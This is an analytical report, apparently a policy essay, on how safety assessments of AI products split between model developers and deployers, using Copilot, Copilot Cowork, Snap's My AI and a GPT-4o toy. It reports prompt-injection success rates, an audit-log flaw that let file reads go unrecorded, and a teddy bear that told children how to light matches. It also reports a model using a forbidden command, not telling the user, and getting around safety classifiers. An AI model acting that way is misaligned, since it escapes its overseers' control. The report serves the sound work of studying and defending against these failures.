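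Other public bodies have chosen different things to assess. An NHS assessment of Copilot left patient information systems out of scope, which removes many of the worst possible mistakes. Copilot's access to web content was on by default for all users, according to the assessment. In Denmark, the data protection impact assessment by the state's finance and IT agencies (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*, 2026) is 245 pages long, and the agencies issued a second version 12 weeks after the first. An accounting firm with 20 employees could not repeat that work each time Microsoft changed the product.

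### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

Dutch institutions have pooled this work. SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research, had outside privacy experts assess Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. SLM, the Ministry of Justice's vendor management office, negotiated with Microsoft for the central government. Together they had far more bargaining power than a single customer would have had.

SURF published its first assessment, a 213-page document, in December 2024. According to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, the assessment identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, and SURF advised against using Copilot until Microsoft dealt with the four. The high risks concerned inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers, as well as which data Microsoft collected about people's use of the product, how long it kept them and whether people could get a proper copy of their own. SLM's *Memo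 M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) also concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully. SLM paused a related study, apparently on fundamental rights, because this type of AI needed additional evaluation methods, and planned to seek guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator.

In reply, Microsoft made several commitments for 4 April 2025. It promised more detail on the types of usage data it processes, why it processes them and how long it typically keeps them. Its commitments on accuracy were less definite. SLM had asked for specific accuracy data on behalf of a national government. Microsoft initially offered to explain the privacy principle in its responsible AI practices and to look into ways for customers to evaluate the accuracy of Copilot's output themselves.

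The negotiations still reduced the risks. The earlier assessment had found four high risks, but Privacy Company, which carried out the new assessment for SURF, reported in September that none remained in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). Two risks were now medium: inaccurate or incomplete personal data in the answers, and Microsoft's retention of pseudonymised usage data for 18 months. Another nine were low. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes the negotiations as extensive and the new assessment as 217 pages long, slightly longer than the earlier one.

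According to Privacy Company, many of the low ratings hold only if institutions take the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing, writing clear rules on AI use and seriously monitoring the quality of the work. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. These could in time form a record of mistakes from many customers using the same product, which no vendor in this field has published.

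The assessors still lacked information about Copilot's filters, and customers could not switch them off or adjust them. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) describes a new filter for "workplace harms", which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace communications. Microsoft developed it in discussion with works councils. Its purpose is good, but a filter can also make an answer incomplete. If a manager asks for a summary of a dispute and Copilot leaves out one person's complaint, the summary may mislead the manager about that person even though every sentence in it is true.

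SURF planned to reassess Copilot after six months. Kimmijser, Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands, reports that in the latest reassessment, dated 27 May 2026, the recommendation had not changed and both medium risks remained. He presents this as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. That is fair, but the result also means that eight months of further work had not lowered either rating.

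On accuracy, Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and does not make decisions for them, so they should review what it writes. Review is better at catching false statements than omissions, because an employee can check a figure against its source but will have trouble noticing that a filter removed something unless they already know what the source contains. On retention, Microsoft says that the maximum period under its general policy is 18 months and that the data do not include customers' content.

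Kimmijser says Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full assessment of this kind, so its amber rating does not show that it is riskier than its competitors. The September assessment covered only paid education licences. It came before Anthropic became a subprocessor, and both updates came before OpenAI became one. These are data protection assessments, so they can't replace tests of how often Copilot follows hidden instructions.

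Microsoft describes the Dutch assessment as support for institutions that still have to do their own assessments. The University of Twente was one institution that used it. *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reported in September that the university would start a pilot for 250 staff despite the remaining risks. Its head of information security, Henk Swaters, pointed to the thorough assessment and to the many employees who were already using AI that the university did not provide. He thought it better to offer a controlled product than to try to stop them. The university expected to know more by the end of the year about how people used it.

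### Snap's My AI

A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public usually has the duty to assess it. Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for all users in April. Many Snapchat users are between 13 and 17.

Snap carried out an impact assessment before launching My AI, but in October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks generative AI posed to people's data, particularly children's. The ICO said it might order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had done a proper assessment, which could amount to withdrawing the product.

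Snap revised the assessment, and the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case in May 2024 without an enforcement order. The new version described in more detail how My AI processed data and argued more fully that this was necessary and proportionate. It also looked more closely at the risks to teenagers, the sensitive things people might tell a chatbot, and the measures to reduce those risks. Snap could make these changes without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model, because they relied on facts it already had about how old its users were, where the chatbot appeared in the app and what it did with their messages.

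The ICO called the case a warning to industry and told companies to assess such risks before they bring a product to market. Other deployers can conclude fairly firmly from the case that a model developer's safety work does not replace an assessment of their own product and users. The case is much weaker evidence about whether My AI was safe to talk to, because the ICO was judging whether Snap's assessment met data protection requirements. An assessment can meet them even if the chatbot still occasionally gives a teenager bad advice.

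The duty to write the assessment also falls on a different party in business software. Snap was the controller for My AI, so it had to assess a product it had built itself. With Copilot, the controller is the accounting firm, a customer that has the same type of legal duty but knows far less about the product than Microsoft does.

### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested several toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its annual report on dangerous toys, published in November 2025. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the testers where to find potentially dangerous objects such as knives and matches, and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual topics in detail and brought up some of them itself. The toys' safeguards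 tended to weaken in longer conversations, so a parent who tried one briefly in a shop might not have noticed a problem.

FoloToy marketed Kumma as a friendly AI companion for children and adults, but does not appear to have published safety results or an account of the toy's risks. A parent could not have learned from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4o how the toy would behave in an hour of conversation with a small child. Other toys in the same tests had stronger, though imperfect, safeguards, which suggests that both the model and the toymaker's choices mattered.

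OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which ban uses that endanger or sexualise minors. The suspension came quickly, but only after PIRG, a consumer group, had tested a few toys and published its findings. OpenAI no longer reviews applications before they launch, and its monitoring had apparently not stopped this one.

FoloToy withdrew its products from sale and announced a safety audit. About a week later, Kumma was on sale again, and FoloToy said it had strengthened the toy's safeguards. According to press reports at the time, the options for FoloToy's toys included OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. A week is enough time to replace a model and rewrite its instructions, but it is a short time to show that a toy is safe over long conversations with children of different ages, so a reader would want to see the test results.

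PIRG's tests show that Kumma could fail badly, but not how often it did so in ordinary play, because the testers chose the topics for some conversations and tried only a handful of toys. The failure rate matters less for a toy than for office software, since one explanation of how to light a match is enough to justify taking the toy off the shelf.

### Faults outside the model

Some failures would not show up in any test of a model. One is a flaw in Copilot's audit log, which records which files people in an organisation open through Copilot and when. Microsoft mentions the flaw in its 2026 report, and it is presumably the one that Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, made public in August 2025. Korman found that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log could omit that Copilot had opened the file. An employee about to leave the company could have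 read confidential documents this way and left little trace.

The flaw was in the software around the model, which failed to record what had happened. The model followed a harmless instruction and may have written a perfect summary, so neither OpenAI's system card nor a test of harmful requests would have revealed the problem. Microsoft has fixed the flaw but, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers. Another researcher had described much the same behaviour a year earlier.

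The flaw could also undermine a customer's risk assessment. In the ICO's draft, Yacomine noted that administrators could use Microsoft's compliance tools to investigate a data breach, and that audit data would be kept for 90 days. But if the log was incomplete, the accounting firm might have checked whether anyone had opened a client's file during that period and wrongly concluded that nobody had.

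Neowin describes another fault of this kind in *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. A bug caused Copilot to summarise emails that customers had marked as confidential, although their data protection rules should have prevented this. Microsoft assumes that some prompt injections will succeed, and sensitivity labels are one of the defences it relies on when they do. Customers who had labelled their emails correctly would have believed that this defence was working.

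Microsoft opened about 600 AI safety and security cases in 2025, which gives some idea of how often outsiders find such faults. According to Microsoft, about 40% were not vulnerabilities or safety harms, or could not be reproduced. Harm from the AI's own behaviour accounted for 13%, less than information disclosure. Prompt injection was still reported often, increasingly in coding agents and as attacks hidden in images or audio.

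A missing log entry would fit the category that security engineers call repudiation, in which someone can act without leaving reliable evidence. Repudiation made up 0.1% of cases, or roughly one case. Such faults may be rare, or few people may look for them, because only someone who already knows what a log should contain can notice a missing entry. The accounting firm could check by asking Copilot to summarise an invented client's file and then looking for the entry in its own log.

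## Risks that neither the developer nor the deployer documents

The accounting firm can check Copilot's log with an invented file, but most risks missing from both the developer's and the deployer's documents are harder for a customer to test. Copilot Cowork running on Claude is a good product to examine for these risks because Anthropic and Microsoft have both published detailed documents about their parts of it.

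### Six risks in Copilot Cowork

In the table below, the developer's column covers Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Many of the card's results also cover Opus 4.8, the stronger of the two Claude models in Cowork when Microsoft launched it. The next column covers Microsoft's June card for Cowork. No customer appears to have published an assessment of Cowork, so the last column covers Microsoft's assessment template and the British and Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

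| Risk | Developer's system card | Microsoft's card | Customer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Measured result | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Harmful content | Measured result | Described without results | Nothing found |
| Prompt injection | Measured result | Described without results | Described without results |
| A wrong action on files or mail | Measured result, with other tools | Described without results | Nothing found |
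| An ungrounded summary | Measured result, for invented facts in general | Described without results | Described without results |
| A change of model | Measured result, for the model alone | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Anthropic has a result for every row of the table, but none comes from Copilot Cowork. Microsoft tested Copilot Cowork but published no results. The last column may be missing entries because the UK regulator's list of risks is not public.

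Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but does not think it could replace the few experts able to develop new ones. Anthropic runs classifiers to block dangerous requests. None of the nine risk tests that Microsoft lists for Cowork covers weapons. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so its classifiers probably check Cowork's requests too, but a customer can't confirm this from Microsoft's card.

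The result for wrong actions is the hardest for the accounting firm to apply. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was less reckless than earlier models but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. During training, it frequently did more than the user requested, especially in coding tasks, where it added fixes, tests and new files. A programmer might welcome an extra fix, but one in the firm's spreadsheets could change a client's figures. The firm can't tell from Anthropic's results how often Claude would make such unrequested changes with Microsoft's tools.

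Gaps like these have five main causes: components that affect one another, products that switch between models, tools that add to a model's dangerous abilities, filters that differ between the tested and the shipped product, and incidents that one company sees but another would have to fix.

### Effects that appear only in combination

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that safety tests miss problems that arise when the components of an AI product affect one another, a process they call a "cascade". In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a therapeutic response. The result is a formal report to the employer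 about a moment of stress, although each component may have worked as its maker intended.

Components can add information to a request, remove material from it, change how the model processes it, apply a user's preferences, or change how the answer looks. These effects can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another. Suppose Copilot retrieves emails about two of the accounting firm's clients, a filter removes one client's name as sensitive, and an employee's saved preference for short answers cuts the source references. Each component would pass a test on its own, but together they leave the model with figures that have no name beside them and the employee with no reference to check.

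Neumann and Singh also note that each company in a cascade usually sees and controls only its own part, so nobody can observe the whole chain or predict how a change will affect the others. Opening up the model would not solve this, because the instructions, filters and other software around it could remain hidden. They expect agents to make the problem worse. An agent may choose its tools while it works, so the chain of components can differ from one request to the next.

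In their survey of existing tests, Neumann and Singh find two main groups. Some tests measure a model's abilities in controlled conditions, or vary one component while leaving the rest alone. Others examine a finished application from the outside, where testers may notice that something went wrong but often can't trace the cause. Hardly anyone studies how the components interact.

The argument is convincing as a description of what current tests leave out, but weaker as evidence of how much harm results, because Neumann and Singh did no experiments and their chatbot case is hypothetical. Their claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" when nobody can observe the interactions goes further than their evidence. Hopkins and colleagues ran experiments on AI supply chains. In one, each company in a chain had to explain its predictions using explanations from the companies before it, and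 the explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer or wider. In another, the fairness choices of a base model's developer changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models built on it. Both results support the general point, though neither experiment involved an office agent.

Testing components separately can give a misleading picture of a product's risk. Suppose a model obeys 2% of hidden instructions, a filter misses 10% of them, and users approve 30% of the harmful actions that result. If these failures are independent, an attack succeeds 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06% of the time. But a well-written message from a supposed client might get past the model, the filter and the user for the same reason. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the other two, the rate is 2%, about 33 times higher. Separate tests of the three defences would give the same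 results in both cases.

Neumann and Singh propose auditing the whole system in addition to testing the model. Auditors would follow data through the points where components meet, vary the product's configuration, and check whether safeguards still work when other parts change. Microsoft could do this for Cowork now, but an outside auditor would need access to the instructions, filters and logs.

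The number of combinations alone does not make such an audit impractical. If Cowork had ten settings that testers could switch on or off, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. But six well-chosen versions are enough to try every pair of settings in all four combinations, and about a dozen will cover every set of three, including a fault like the one with the missing name. Each version still needs many attempts to reveal a rare failure.

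A better objection is that publishing safety-related system prompts could help attackers write jailbreaks for them. Neumann and Singh acknowledge this risk and suggest selective or controlled disclosure. An auditor could inspect the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the failure rates. This would also protect most trade secrets, but customers would have to trust the auditor.

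### Products that switch between models

Cowork's default setting is Auto, which picks a model to suit the task. In June, Microsoft also offered a mode in which Claude Sonnet does the work and Claude Opus reviews it for accuracy and completeness. A badge in the conversation shows which model produced each response. The badge is useful when something goes wrong, but it doesn't help a customer estimate the risk beforehand.

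The success rate of prompt injections can depend heavily on the model. For its Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections across 28 scenarios, which it had developed with the security company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other model developers. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 20.0% for Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Microsoft announced in July that the GPT-5.6 "family" was available in Cowork, so a customer who knew only that name would not know which of these rates was relevant.

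Anthropic published the comparison and tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. No model in the comparison ran inside Copilot. But suppose the same single-attempt rates applied there, and Auto sent 80% of Cowork's requests to Opus 4.8 and 20% to Sol. About six in ten successful attacks would then come through Sol, so an assessment based only on Opus 4.8 would miss most of the risk.

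Switching between models can have surprising effects even when the same developer makes them. In some of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, safety classifiers passed certain requests to the older Opus 4.8. The combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 was generally the better-behaved model. Anthropic still considered the combination safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm. That conclusion seems reasonable, but nobody could have reached it from the two models' separate results.

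There is less evidence on agents that hand work to other agents, as Cowork can now do. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review a draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment. The review noted that the draft did not cover this situation, although early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other agents without checking them. Anthropic found the criticism broadly reasonable and plans to study the subject. For now, a customer has little basis for assuming that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

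Customers also have little time to assess each model. Microsoft announced new language models for Copilot on ten dates between 27 April and 11 November 2026, about once every three weeks. Two of the models, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each became available on the date of its Anthropic system card. The Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long. Administrators can turn off individual models, but few could have read the card before deciding whether to do so.

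One remedy is a machine-readable list of components. Software companies already publish such lists, called software bills of materials, so that customers can check automatically whether a product contains a faulty component. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models. A list for Cowork could give each model's exact version, its host, the date it was added and a link to its developer's model card. The accounting firm's software could then alert someone whenever an entry changed.

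Deployers might object that the list would reveal trade secrets or tell attackers which model to prepare for. Neither worry is very strong in Cowork's case, because the badge already names the model and Microsoft could leave out the rules Auto uses to choose one. The list's more serious weakness is that it does not show how the parts behave together. A customer would know when to repeat its tests, but would still have to run them or get the results from Microsoft.

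### Dangerous abilities and a deployer's tools

Microsoft's safety framework appears not to cover licensed models that the company uses unmodified, so testing them for severe risks falls to their developers. Those developers usually test without the deployer's tools.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows how much depends on the setting. Anthropic gave the model simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and measuring results. The model had to obtain a phone number and an email address to set up an account, and keep the campaign going when the platforms banned accounts. To measure Opus 5's full ability, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. On the hardest level, it scored 23.5 out of 32 in a campaign to discourage voting and 26 in one to inflame social divisions. Opus 4.8 scored 21 and 24. Anthropic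 concluded that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. The fully trained versions of both models refused to take part.

Cowork offers different tools, including a company's email, Teams and browser. Someone who took over an employee's account could use Cowork to write convincing messages to colleagues, based on real projects and past correspondence. The model would be no more skilled than in Anthropic's test, but it would have access to information and trusted accounts that the test did not include. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Cowork this way, and Microsoft's permissions and monitoring would limit some of the damage. The risk is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

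The deployer could repeat only the severe-risk tests whose results its tools might change. For Cowork, that would mean tests for fraud, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, but not biology. This would avoid most of the duplicated work, but a fully trained model may refuse Microsoft's tests. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do if somebody got around them. Anthropic can test a helpful-only version, but may be unwilling to give such a dangerous model to another company.

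Microsoft could instead give Anthropic a test copy of Cowork's tools, and Anthropic could run the tests with its own helpful-only model. Trade secrets are an obstacle, since Microsoft also develops models and the two companies sell competing agents. A government institute could run the tests for both companies. The UK AI Security Institute already tested Opus 5's ability to attack simulated computer networks before its release, so adding a deployer's tools would extend an existing arrangement. A short statement of whether the tools raised the risk would give customers information that neither card contains, without publishing details that would help criminals.

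### Filters that differ between the tested and the shipped product

The evidence is strongest for this gap because Anthropic tested the same models with and without safeguards. In three sets of tests, attackers hid instructions in material the models would read as they worked. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
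|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Using a computer's screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

In the coding and screen tests, the safeguards were programs that scan whatever the model reads for hidden instructions. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier to block dangerous actions. With auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with almost a third without it. In the screen test, however, the safeguards stopped less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, and moving to Opus 5 helped far more than adding them did.

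These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would face, because Anthropic gave the attackers advantages that real ones usually lack, such as many attempts at the same target. The differences between the columns are more useful than the rates themselves. Copilot Cowork includes technology behind Claude Cowork and has been able to browse since the summer, so the browser test looks like the closest match. But Microsoft does not mention auto mode or an equivalent in its June card. Depending on Microsoft's own safeguards, Copilot Cowork on Opus 4.8 could resemble the 31.5% result or the 0.08% one, and a customer can't tell which is closer.

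Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's own safeguards made up for the loss. A deployer that upgraded without those safeguards would have made its product easier to attack. Microsoft named Opus 4.7 in its Cowork card, but the product launched with Opus 4.8.

A card for the individual agent could close much of this gap, though the AI Agent Index found none for a product built on a licensed model. A useful card would list each safeguard, state whether it was active during the developer's tests and whether it is active in the shipped product, and give a few test results from the finished agent. Microsoft's Cowork card already has the right headings but lacks the comparison of safeguards and the test results.

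Deployers could reduce the considerable work of writing a new card for every model by reusing most of the text and updating the results with an automated test. Developers could also share their test cases, so that Microsoft and Anthropic could run the same attacks on their own products and compare how often they succeed. But once many companies have a test, its questions can leak into training data, making a good score less informative. Anthropic keeps its browser test out of training for this reason, and would probably want to share it with only a few deployers, under strict conditions.

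### Incidents that one company sees and another could fix

Anthropic monitors how its own staff use Claude, and found a few cases of Opus 5 getting around restrictions. In one, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command. When the permitted method failed, it rationalized using the command anyway and didn't tell the user. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. At a rate just under 0.01%, an employer whose staff generated 100,000 responses a week could see nearly ten cases a week.

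Anthropic could detect these cases because it had the records and knew what to look for. When the same model runs in another company's product, the records may belong to someone else. The preview of Claude Fable 5 in Cowork was an exception, because Anthropic kept the data. Microsoft collects ratings and comments from Cowork's users and, according to its card, uses them to improve Cowork. The card doesn't specify whether Anthropic receives any of this feedback.

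A single customer can't easily recognise a rare fault. Suppose Cowork puts the wrong client's figures in one draft out of 10,000, and each of 500 accounting firms produces 2,000 drafts a month. A typical firm would see the error about once in five months and might blame a careless employee. Across all the firms, it would happen about 100 times a month. Anyone who could see all the cases would soon notice a pattern and could look for its cause.

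Partnership on AI has recommended that companies exchange information about use and incidents. For Cowork, Microsoft and Anthropic could agree on a short list of faults to count, such as wrong recipients, mixed-up clients and successful prompt injections. Microsoft would send Anthropic monthly totals for each model, with a few examples. Anthropic would reply with any known cause and tell Microsoft about similar reports from other deployers. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board was a precedent for sharing evidence before a release, so sharing it afterwards is plausible.

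Privacy is the main difficulty. The most informative example of a misdirected letter contains two clients' confidential information, and the accounting firm may have no right to pass it on. Microsoft could rebuild the case with invented clients and check that the fault still occurs, but this takes time and won't always work. Both companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Microsoft might not want a competitor to know how often its product fails, and Anthropic might not want Microsoft to know which other customers have had trouble. Monthly totals would reveal less than individual reports, so they are a sensible place to start.

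Version 2.0 of the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework could make such agreements visible. Its separate questions for developers and deployers are easier to answer, but risks that arise between the two can still go unreported if each company describes only its own role. It would help if developers and deployers each had to explain which test results and incident reports they send to the other. Readers could then look for discrepancies, for example if Microsoft reported sending Anthropic monthly totals and Anthropic reported receiving nothing from deployers.

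Better questions would not make the reports compulsory, verified or specific to one product, so Cowork's particular faults could still go unnoticed in a report that also covers Microsoft's other products. But answering the questions could take only one extra paragraph for each major supplier, which is little work compared with an audit or a full card.

### Whether a model card and a short note can be enough

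Someone could object that most products don't need this much documentation. If the developer has tested a model thoroughly, a deployer could link to the model card and add a page on what the product is for, what data it uses and when to check the output. Longer documents cost money, go out of date and often go unread. A small company that has to audit a simple writing tool as if it were an autonomous agent may decide not to release it.

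This argument works well for some products. Suppose the accounting firm uses a chatbot to suggest titles for its newsletter. The chatbot can't open files or send anything, the user sees every suggestion, and a bad title wastes a few seconds. The model's general test results apply fairly well because the deployer has added little that could change them. An audit of how the product's components interact would not be worth the money.

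The argument fails when a product only looks simple. A chatbot without tools might seem harmless, as might the teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o and had no access to anyone's email, but some users of such products may be young or in distress. Anthropic tested how its models handle longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 69% of the conversations without a system prompt, and 90% on Anthropic's own chatbot, with its safety instructions. In similar tests on child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%. The small samples leave several percentage points of uncertainty, but the chatbot did better in both sets of tests, and Anthropic urges other companies to add comparable safeguards. A homework helper that runs on the model without these safeguards but links to Anthropic's card could lead parents to think the better figures apply.

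A product can also stop being low-risk while keeping the same name. Cowork gained access to websites and began acting on incoming messages within about ten weeks of its launch. The way people use a product can change too. An employee who first asked for newsletter titles might later paste in a client's accounts and ask for a letter.

A short note is therefore enough only if the product has no access to private data beyond what the user enters and cannot act without the user. Its likely users should also be adults who can recognise a bad answer, and the deployer should have tested it for the one or two harms that its purpose makes most likely. The note should list the exact model, the developer's safeguards that are active, the result of the deployer's own test and where to report a problem. In it, the deployer should also commit to a fuller assessment before connecting the product to email,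 files or the web. The accounting firm would learn more about how a product behaves from this one-page note than it learns about Cowork from Microsoft's much longer card.
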